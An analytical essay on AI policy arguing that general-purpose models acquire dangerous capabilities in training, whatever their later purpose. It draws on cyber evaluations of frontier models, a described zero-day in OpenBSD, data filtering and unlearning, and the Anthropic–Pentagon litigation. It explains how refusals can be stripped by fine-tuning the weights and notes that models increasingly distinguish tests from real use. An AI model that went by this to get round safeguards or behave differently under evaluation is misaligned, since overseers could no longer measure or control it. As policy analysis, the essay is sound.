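# Why dangerous AI model capabilities exist before anyone knows what the model will be used for

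## The argument and the terms it needs

Authorities license a chemical plant for what it makes. The operator names the substances and quantities before the plant opens, so an inspector can check whether the site's precautions match the dangers of those substances. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks and go into many products, and its developer finishes it before knowing who will use it and for what. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on civilian and military uses of such models, gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that someone could adapt to battlefield triage.

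Even so, whether an AI law covers a system often depends on the system's purpose. The EU's AI Act excludes systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. South Korea's framework act on AI similarly exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security, and a presidential decree defines which AI qualifies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys places that write AI rules but host no developer of the most advanced models, and reports comparable exemptions across its sample.

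One objection to such exemptions is that they cannot remove a hazard, because a model acquires its capabilities in training and keeps them whatever anyone later does with it. Schwab and colleagues write that training establishes the capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application makes them visible. Whether the objection holds depends on what a few terms mean, and policy debates often confuse these terms with one another.

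### Models, systems and weights

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the AI Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is general, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems. Many authors call this a foundation model. The definition does not include a purpose. *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" separately, and only for AI systems, as the use the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions.

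An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, data access and permissions through which people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Turning a model into a system takes very little, since the European Commission's published answers on the Act count even an interface as a system component. The same model can therefore be part of two very different systems, such as a tax helpdesk and a military planning tool.

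Physically, the model is its weights, the numbers learned in training that set the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. Hickey points out that they fit into relatively small files, which makes them easy to move or steal without detection. A developer can also release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), downstream users can then use and modify the model without restriction.

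Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict text or other data from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images. This costs far less than pretraining, so Hickey expects that adapting a civilian model for military use could be cheap.

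After training, a developer may use a model only within its own organisation, which is called internal deployment. Many of a provider's duties in EU law begin later, when it places a model or system on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then.

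### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is something a model can do when someone competently prompts, equips and tests it, whether or not it normally does so. A propensity is something the model tends to do by default. A model that declines every request for malicious code has a low propensity to write it, but may be very good at writing it. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance, and an evaluator who makes little effort may record a refusal as an inability. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires providers to examine sources of risk beyond capabilities, including propensities such as a tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact.

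Safeguards are measures that limit what users get from a model, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, access controls and terms of use. They affect risk, which is the likelihood and severity of harm given the model's users, access and safeguards. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and in this argument the hazard is a dangerous capability. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term more broadly in its glossary, as any event or activity that could cause harm.) If a model is skilled at breaking into computer networks, the hazard is the same whether ten vetted employees use it on a closed network or ten thousand strangers have a copy of the weights, but the risk is much higher in the second case.

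For a proprietary model, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts an assessment of the system as the provider intends to run it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, the assessment measures what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. Under this framework, an open-weight model therefore crosses a given threshold for malicious use with less capability at release than a proprietary model does. Anyone who speaks of "testing the model" has to specify whether they mean the system as the provider runs it or what an outsider could get from the weights.

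### Rules that follow purpose and rules that follow capability

A purpose-based exemption removes AI from a law because of what people use it for. A capability-based duty is a legal obligation triggered by what a model can do, or by a proxy for that. The usual proxy is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and attaches further duties to it, though the provider may argue that its model is an exception. Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and also requires the model to meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. A model trained with compute between the two thresholds is therefore in the EU's stricter class but outside Korea's.

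Of the twenty jurisdictions, no other makes a duty depend on a property of the model itself. Schwab and colleagues also counted prohibitions, and found that prohibitions on what an actor does with a system outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one. They comment that enforcing prohibitions on use has to wait for harm. Laws usually regulate AI by its purpose, and the exemptions are part of this wider pattern.

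Compute is a disputed proxy for capability. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) object in *Mind the Gap* that developers have produced equally capable replicas of large models with much less compute, and that almost no model at the time reached the 10^26 operations at which a 2023 US executive order required reports. Their objection concerns how to find dangerous models, and leaves open whether a dangerous capability should create a duty once an assessor has found it.

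An assessor is anyone with the access and the mandate to test a model for dangerous capabilities. It may be the developer, a public institute, a regulator or an auditor. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar body, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on what it finds.

### The five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A general-purpose AI model's capabilities arise in training.
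2. They stay in the weights under every later use.
3. A purpose-based exemption changes who must assess a use. It does not change what the weights can do.
4. Some models reach exempt users, or no outside users at all, without assessment.
5. So exempting purposes cannot remove the hazard.

Step 1 is a technical claim about causes. It would be false if dangerous abilities came mainly from what people add after training, such as tools, connected databases or extra computing time for each answer. The evidence is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use. The techniques applied after pretraining still change the weights, so they fit the claim. Extra compute at the time of use does not change the weights, and neither does scaffolding, the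 software that lets a model plan and use tools. The definition of capability covers some of these gains, since it includes what a model can do when competently equipped. But under that definition, a model's measured capability can rise long after training with no change in the weights, and an assessment from the day training ended will miss the rise.

Khlaaf and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They argue that AI is distinctive because of its training data, and that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the data they have learned from. They say this is why companies and armed forces fine-tune commercial models on military data. If they are right, some military capabilities first appear when a model is specialised for an exempt user, and an assessor who saw only the general version would not have found them. Khlaaf and colleagues also hold that personal data already inside commercial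 models can serve surveillance and targeting, so their account supports step 1 for some capabilities and weakens it for others.

Step 2 is also technical, and an experiment could refute it. Running a model does not change its weights, so the open question is whether a developer can deliberately remove a capability. A counterexample would be a method that removes a capability so thoroughly that a skilled team with the weights could not restore it by fine-tuning using fewer resources than building it from scratch would take. A filter that only blocks the output would not count.

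Step 3 combines a legal claim with a near-truism, that a clause about scope does not change a model's weights. The legal claim depends on the wording of each statute. An exemption may cancel an assessment, pass it to a defence ministry, or leave the developer's duties unchanged. The claim fails for any statute that leaves every duty with the same assessor. It would also fail if an exemption came with a condition on the weights, for example that armed forces may use only models trained separately for them. Khlaaf and colleagues think such separation may be necessary for military security.

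Step 4 is empirical, and "without assessment" can mean either that no law required a test or that nobody tested the model. The record on the first is fairly clear for the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed. Apart from EU law and Korea's act, they found almost no rules that apply to a model before its developer releases it. The second claim is much stronger and does not follow from the first. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. In the same year, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, which they could only have learned by assessing them. Refuting step 4 in the stronger sense would require showing that every sufficiently capable model was assessed before its first exempt or internal use.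 Secrecy makes this hard to prove or disprove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about the systems companies use internally, and Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey because researchers cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one where governments do not publish their rules.

Step 5 follows from the first three steps, provided "hazard" keeps its narrow meaning. Step 4 is not needed for that inference, but it explains why the conclusion matters. If an assessor had examined every model before it reached anyone, an exemption would still leave the hazard in place, but the hazard would be known. The five steps alone are not enough to determine risk, because the same dangerous model may pose a low risk in a ministry with a closed network and a few trained users, and a high risk in one that removes the refusals and connects the model to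 weapons.

### A strong conclusion and a modest one

People can use this argument to call for two different kinds of law. The stronger version would attach all duties to models, whatever people use them for, while the more modest version would only require some assessment before anyone knows a model's purpose.

The strong conclusion needs a premise that the five steps do not contain, that a model's capabilities determine which precautions each use requires. This premise is hard to defend. Hickey considers it very difficult in principle to sort capabilities into military and civilian ones, but also writes that whether a system is military depends on who uses it, which no test of the weights will show. Schwab and colleagues favour more attention to models, but still hold that obligations during development and obligations during deployment cannot simply replace each other.

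The modest conclusion requires only that somebody has tested the model beforehand, so it is compatible with exempting military uses, with regulating them under a separate military regime, and with any number of duties on deployers. But it too depends on a further premise, that testing a model without knowing its purpose yields useful information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to doubt this premise. Performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Some critics go further and deny that safety is a property of models at all. If they are right, that would count against both conclusions.

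A government can most easily require such a test of a developer on its own territory, but by Schwab and colleagues' count, none of the twenty jurisdictions they cover hosts a frontier developer. Most of these jurisdictions' rules therefore apply to parties that are easier to reach, such as deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms, which get involved after the model has been trained.

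## How training produces capabilities that nobody specified

The developer of a general-purpose AI model chooses the training data, the amount of computation and a measure of success. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it does better on that measure. Nobody writes instructions for individual tasks, as a programmer would for software that sorts invoices, so the developer learns what the finished model can do largely by testing it.

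### From predicting text to finding flaws

In pretraining, the procedure feeds the model passages from a very large collection of text and code. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the error is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to more text.

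The training objective does not specify any skills, but many skills lower the error because some text is hard to predict without them. Suppose the data include a program with a subtle mistake, followed by an engineer's explanation of the mistake. A model that can find the mistake will predict more of the explanation than one that can only imitate the style of such explanations. The same is true of predicting the next line of a proof or the results section of a virology paper. A developer who trains on broad data therefore gets some mixture of the skills that help predict those data, including harmful ones, and cannot tell from the objective what that mixture will be.

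Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, strengthens part of this mixture. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic checker runs the program to see whether the repair works. Training then adjusts the weights to make whatever the model did in its successful attempts more likely. Over many thousands of tasks, the model gets better at reading long programs, guessing where a fault lies, testing the guess and starting again when it is wrong. An attacker needs the same skills, because breaking in through a security hole, like closing it, requires finding it and understanding why the program misbehaves.

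### Why total error is predictable and particular skills are not

Developers can predict a model's average error rather well. It tends to fall along a smooth curve as training compute grows, which researchers often write as

L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

Here C is the compute and L₀ is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer estimates the constants a and b from small training runs. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute reduces the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent. The developer can calculate this reduction before paying for the large run.

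The curve is an average, so it gives little information about particular skills. Suppose predicting one token in a million requires spotting a certain kind of memory fault, and a model that learns to do this cuts its error on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average error over all tokens falls by 0.000004. Nobody would notice that drop on the curve, but the model would have gained a skill that an attacker could use.

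Long tasks are even harder to forecast, because a chain of actions fails if any necessary step fails. A model with a 90 per cent chance of success at each of 32 independent steps completes the whole chain about 3 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it does so about 52 per cent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because the steps of a real attack differ in difficulty and depend on one another. But they show how steady improvement at individual steps can look like a sudden ability to complete the whole task, and that some of the suddenness comes from what testers choose to count.

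In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues called this difficulty the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". They warned that the most advanced models could have dangerous capabilities that are unpredictable or undetected, and that downstream users who are hard to identify beforehand would have access to them. A developer might therefore deploy a model without knowing all the harms it has to guard against. They concluded that regulation should cover a model's whole life, including its development.

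Since then, the kinds of danger have become less surprising. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on dangerous capabilities, in December 2023, and later described it as a way to plan for biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities before models had them at a high level. The timing has been harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models then substantially exceeded both trends, and leaves open whether they belong to a new, faster trend. An average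 over many tasks should be smoother than progress in any single skill, but forecasts based on this one were wrong within a few months.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

One of those two models was Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and describes as a general-purpose language model. In testing, it found previously unknown security flaws, or zero-days, in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits for them, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed.

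Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that the company did not explicitly train the model to have these capabilities, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. It adds that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme that gave selected defenders early access, likewise calls the model's cyber strength a direct result of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software.

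For example, the model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When data packets go missing between two computers, the receiver can report which ranges did arrive, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the remaining gaps. Its code checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start. A second mistake was in code that ran only if the start was both below the gap and above the highest byte already acknowledged. Those conditions seem contradictory, but a start roughly 2^31 away from the real position met both, because OpenBSD compares positions as 32-bit numbers that wrap around. The system then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

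The model found the 27-year-old flaw after researchers gave it the source code and a closed environment in which to run it, and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. A thousand such runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The model read the code closely, did arithmetic and tested repeatedly, as a maintainer looking for bugs to fix would have done.

Khlaaf and colleagues claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the data they have learned from. This example counts against that claim if it means that a model can only repeat known answers. Nobody had reported the flaw, so the model cannot have remembered it, and Carlini and colleagues chose zero-days as a test partly for that reason. But mistakes with wrapping numbers are an old and well-documented kind of bug, so the result is still compatible with a broader version of the claim, in which the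 model recombines what its data contain.

The change from Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was large and quick. A month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two models on harder academic benchmarks. In ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, since patched, a model must break into a target within two hours and retrieve a hidden code. In ExploitBench, it must progress from a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, to full control of the V8 process.

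| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181, in a rerun of the experiment | Carlini and colleagues |
| Complete takeover of a program's control flow, from about 7,000 entry points in open-source software | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws, successes through the intended flaw | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
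| ExploitBench, 41 flaws, full control of the V8 process | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |

Anthropic ran its own models in all these tests, but ExploitBench's developers verified the results and transcripts for their benchmark. Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

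Most benchmarks test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion combines many skills over hours or days. To test whether a model can do this, AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which the attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The attacker surveys the network, exploits weaknesses, steals credentials, moves between machines and reverse-engineers programs. In the original tests, the model worked through an ordinary agent program and had access to Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools.

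AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. The improvement in steps was moderate, but anyone who had looked only at completed attacks would have seen no progress before April.

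AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of Mythos Preview. This version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to results AISI published in May. It also completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had not completed "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the network's ordinary office-computing parts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second developer had matched Anthropic's April version within weeks.

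Both sets of results came from a model with the same name, and AISI notes that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release. A certificate issued to "Claude Mythos Preview" in April would have covered a weaker model than the one with that name in May, so an assessor has to specify which set of weights "the model" refers to.

The simulated networks are easy targets. They have no active defenders and often lack the defensive tools that real companies use, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attacker also starts inside the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself, but does not claim to know whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so the scores probably understate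 what it could do for a user who allowed more tokens.

### How far the skill was a by-product

AISI measured what Mythos Preview can do, but the public has to rely on Anthropic for the claim that nobody aimed for those capabilities. The phrase "explicitly train" is also ambiguous, because a large collection of coding exercises may contain many security bugs without anyone thinking of it as cyber training. Anthropic's account is consistent with the results it reported in the model's system card, the document that sets out a model's tests and risks, where scores also rose sharply on many general benchmarks.

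Later models give further indirect evidence. Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, but its cyber performance still rose, according to Quartz (2026). In tests on open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger cyber model. But Opus 5 turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 did so in 13. Anthropic says any cyber skill in the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 likely emerges from general capabilities, the same explanation it gives for Mythos Preview.

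The figures for Opus 5 suggest that the by-product account explains finding flaws better than it explains exploiting them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* claims that the model has the best results of any on certain tests of coding and knowledge work, but places it behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. If exploit-writing simply followed from coding ability, it would be odd for Opus 5 to trail there. However, the two models may differ in much besides cyber training, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

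Developers have also deliberately tried to raise or lower models' cyber capabilities. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to identify software vulnerabilities, SecurityBrief Asia reported, and it was the first model the company treated as having "High" cyber capability. Anthropic, quoted by ITPro, said it experimented while training Claude Opus 4.7 with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them while keeping the rest. It is hard to tell how well this worked. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, but in a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money, Cheng and colleagues found that it could exploit one contract that no other Anthropic model they tried, except Mythos Preview, could exploit.

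A capability that first appears as a by-product of training can later become a selling point. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents the Mythos line as the company's most capable class of model for cybersecurity and biology research. However the first Mythos model acquired these skills, Anthropic knew about them when it built the later ones, so "nobody specified" describes at most how such a capability first appears.

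### The order of events for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how late in a model's development its maker may recognise such a capability. The company's framework has a level above High, called Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

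- On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it Critical, the first model to receive that designation.
- On 3 September, OpenAI released it, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber functions.

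OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the August announcement, after evaluations from "the past few days". Until then, none of its models had gone above High. The company spent the following weeks collecting evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test material, and built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed V8 flaws. While working on these, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

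OpenAI reports these abilities without explaining what in Astra's training produced them, so the case adds little about whether such abilities are by-products of training. It is more useful on timing, because OpenAI made the designation before the public had the model. The definition of Critical requires that a model be able to break "hardened" systems, but it doesn't mention who will use the model or for what. A developer can therefore test for this ability without knowing who the customer will be.

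### Removing the knowledge before training

All the evidence so far comes from observing finished models. To show that certain training data causes a capability, researchers have to train comparable models with and without that data. This would be extremely expensive for the most advanced models, but Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did it on a smaller scale in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They built a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, and trained multiple 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

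The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models were substantially resistant for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times better than existing post-training methods.

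The result supports the claim that capabilities arise in training, since changing only the data produced the difference. It also complicates the claim that a developer cannot get rid of them. The model in *Deep Ignorance* never acquired the knowledge, so the developer did not have to remove it. An attacker with the weights would have to teach the model the subject, which takes more data and computing than removing a trained refusal.

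Filtering has a limit, however. When the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could still use it. A model that has learned to read technical biology in general can apply that ability to a hazardous paper it has never seen, and a search tool could fetch the paper. An assessor who tests only the model, without tools or documents, would correctly find that it lacks the dangerous knowledge, but the next user could supply that knowledge in a document.

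It is also unclear how far the method extends. Models of 6.9 billion parameters are small by current standards, and a larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data. Cyber skill is probably a harder case than biology. Hazardous biology depends considerably on specific facts, which a filter can look for, but much of what Mythos Preview did in OpenBSD required only a good understanding of ordinary code. A developer who deleted every security manual from the training data could still produce a model that notices when a program fails to check the start of a range. Preventing that would mean giving up much of the model's coding ability too.

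Developers therefore have more control over some dangerous capabilities than over others. They can leave a body of knowledge out of the training data, and they can add or withhold targeted training, so the capabilities that result from these choices are not purely accidental. But they make each choice once, for every later user of those weights. If they filter out pathogen research to keep it from would-be attackers, vaccine laboratories using the model also lose access to it until someone supplies it again.

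## Why safeguards and terms of use leave the capability in place

A developer can still limit what users get from a finished model. But its safeguards leave the model's abilities in place, and somebody can switch off each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model's behaviour | The developer, by making a version without them; anyone who holds the weights, by further training |
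| Input and output filters | The traffic between user and model | Whoever runs the model |
| Access controls | People | Whoever runs the model; a thief who copies the weights avoids them |
| Terms of use | The parties to a contract | The parties, by agreeing on new terms; a user can also break them |

### How the four safeguards work

Trained refusals are the only safeguard in the table that changes the weights. The developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, which makes it less inclined to help with them. Developers can check that the capability survives, because they also make versions without the refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic used this version to test how well the model could run an online influence campaign. A test of the refusing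 version would have measured mainly how often it refused. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but it calls the result inconclusive because the test may be too easy and its targets were simulated people.

Refusals also vary with circumstances. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The model did better on Anthropic's chat website because the company adds safety instructions to the system prompt, a text that the operator of a service writes, places before every conversation, and can delete.

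A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores each request or answer for danger and blocks those above a threshold the operator chooses. When malicious requests are rare, even a good filter blocks many harmless ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a filter catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. It stops 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic describes the same trade-off for Fable 5.1. The company chose a wide safety margin, so the model's filters block some harmless work and are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

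When filters mistakenly block legitimate requests, security researchers and biologists are affected most, because their ordinary work resembles an attacker's. Access controls let a developer check a customer's identity and employer, then loosen the filters for that customer alone. But the developer is using identity to infer purpose, and a laboratory that passes the check honestly may later hire someone who misuses the account.

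Terms of use depend entirely on the parties' willingness to keep them and the developer's ability to notice a breach. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can check traffic for breaches and close accounts. If the customer runs the model on a closed network, the developer may never find out about a breach.

### Trying to remove the capability itself

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a finished model lose a chosen body of knowledge. In its simplest form, the developer adjusts the weights to lower

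L = L_keep − λ · L_forget

L_keep is the model's error on ordinary text, L_forget is its error on the text it should unlearn, and λ is the weight the developer gives to forgetting. The procedure therefore makes the model worse at predicting the dangerous material and is meant to keep it good at everything else.

A high error on that material does not prove that the knowledge is gone. The training may have changed only the last steps between the knowledge and the answer, in which case unlearning would be closer to a very thorough refusal. To check, a researcher can retrain the unlearned model on the subject and give the same training to a model that was never trained on it. If the unlearned model learns the subject much faster, it had kept much of the knowledge it seemed to lose.

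*Deep Ignorance* found that filtering the training data held up far better against retraining than existing post-training methods did. Unlearning is a post-training method, so this result is evidence against relying on it when outsiders have the model's weights, though better methods may appear.

Even a perfect method would come too late for copies already in use. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that nobody can update a model in Anthropic's Claude family the way people update conventional software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. If a customer runs the old model on its own systems, the customer must agree to the replacement.

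### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They have identical weights, and Anthropic calls them two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public, and its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic started with a verification programme for the life sciences and planned to add one for cybersecurity soon after. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could get Mythos 5.1 at launch.

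Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic based these conclusions on tests of Mythos 5.1 because it uses that less restricted configuration to measure underlying capability, and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public experiences. The two have identical weights, so the model behind Fable 5.1 is also capable of helping someone make a known weapon. The configurations differ in how likely a member of the public is to get that help.

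Anthropic can move the boundary between the two products without any retraining. It designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same kinds of risky exchange as those of its predecessor, Fable 5, except that every user can now search source code for vulnerabilities. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can also buy Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest patches. A company outside the verification programmes can therefore use the less restricted configuration, but only through that product.

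Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, worked on the same principle. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could not reason well enough to complete them. This has an advantage over a refusal, because a user who persuades the weaker model to help gains less. But it protects only against requests that the filter flags as risky, and the stronger model remains just as capable on all the others.

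OpenAI divides the users of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while selected users get looser limits. The refusals may keep the public from repeating what Astra did in OpenAI's tests, but Astra is still designated Critical.

### Two limits in a military contract

Terms of use are the easiest safeguard to change, because changing them requires no engineering. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was about two such terms.

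The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared its protections with those of the commercial Claude, which combines training, real-time safeguards that can intervene, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the real-time safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy was also looser. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model.

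Anthropic gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A contract clause can address both concerns, but it cannot make a model more reliable or less able to sort through people's records.

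In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

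At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and in early March Hegseth formally made the designation. If Anthropic had agreed or been compelled, a change of wording would have opened the same model to new uses.

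### What the courts decided

Hegseth acted under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts, with opposite results.

On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the statute at issue, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer pressed this claim, and the undisputed evidence was that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

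The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas traced the exclusion of Claude to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the judges could uphold the designation without rejecting the California ruling. The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that this requires no hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises her view that the statute does require malice.

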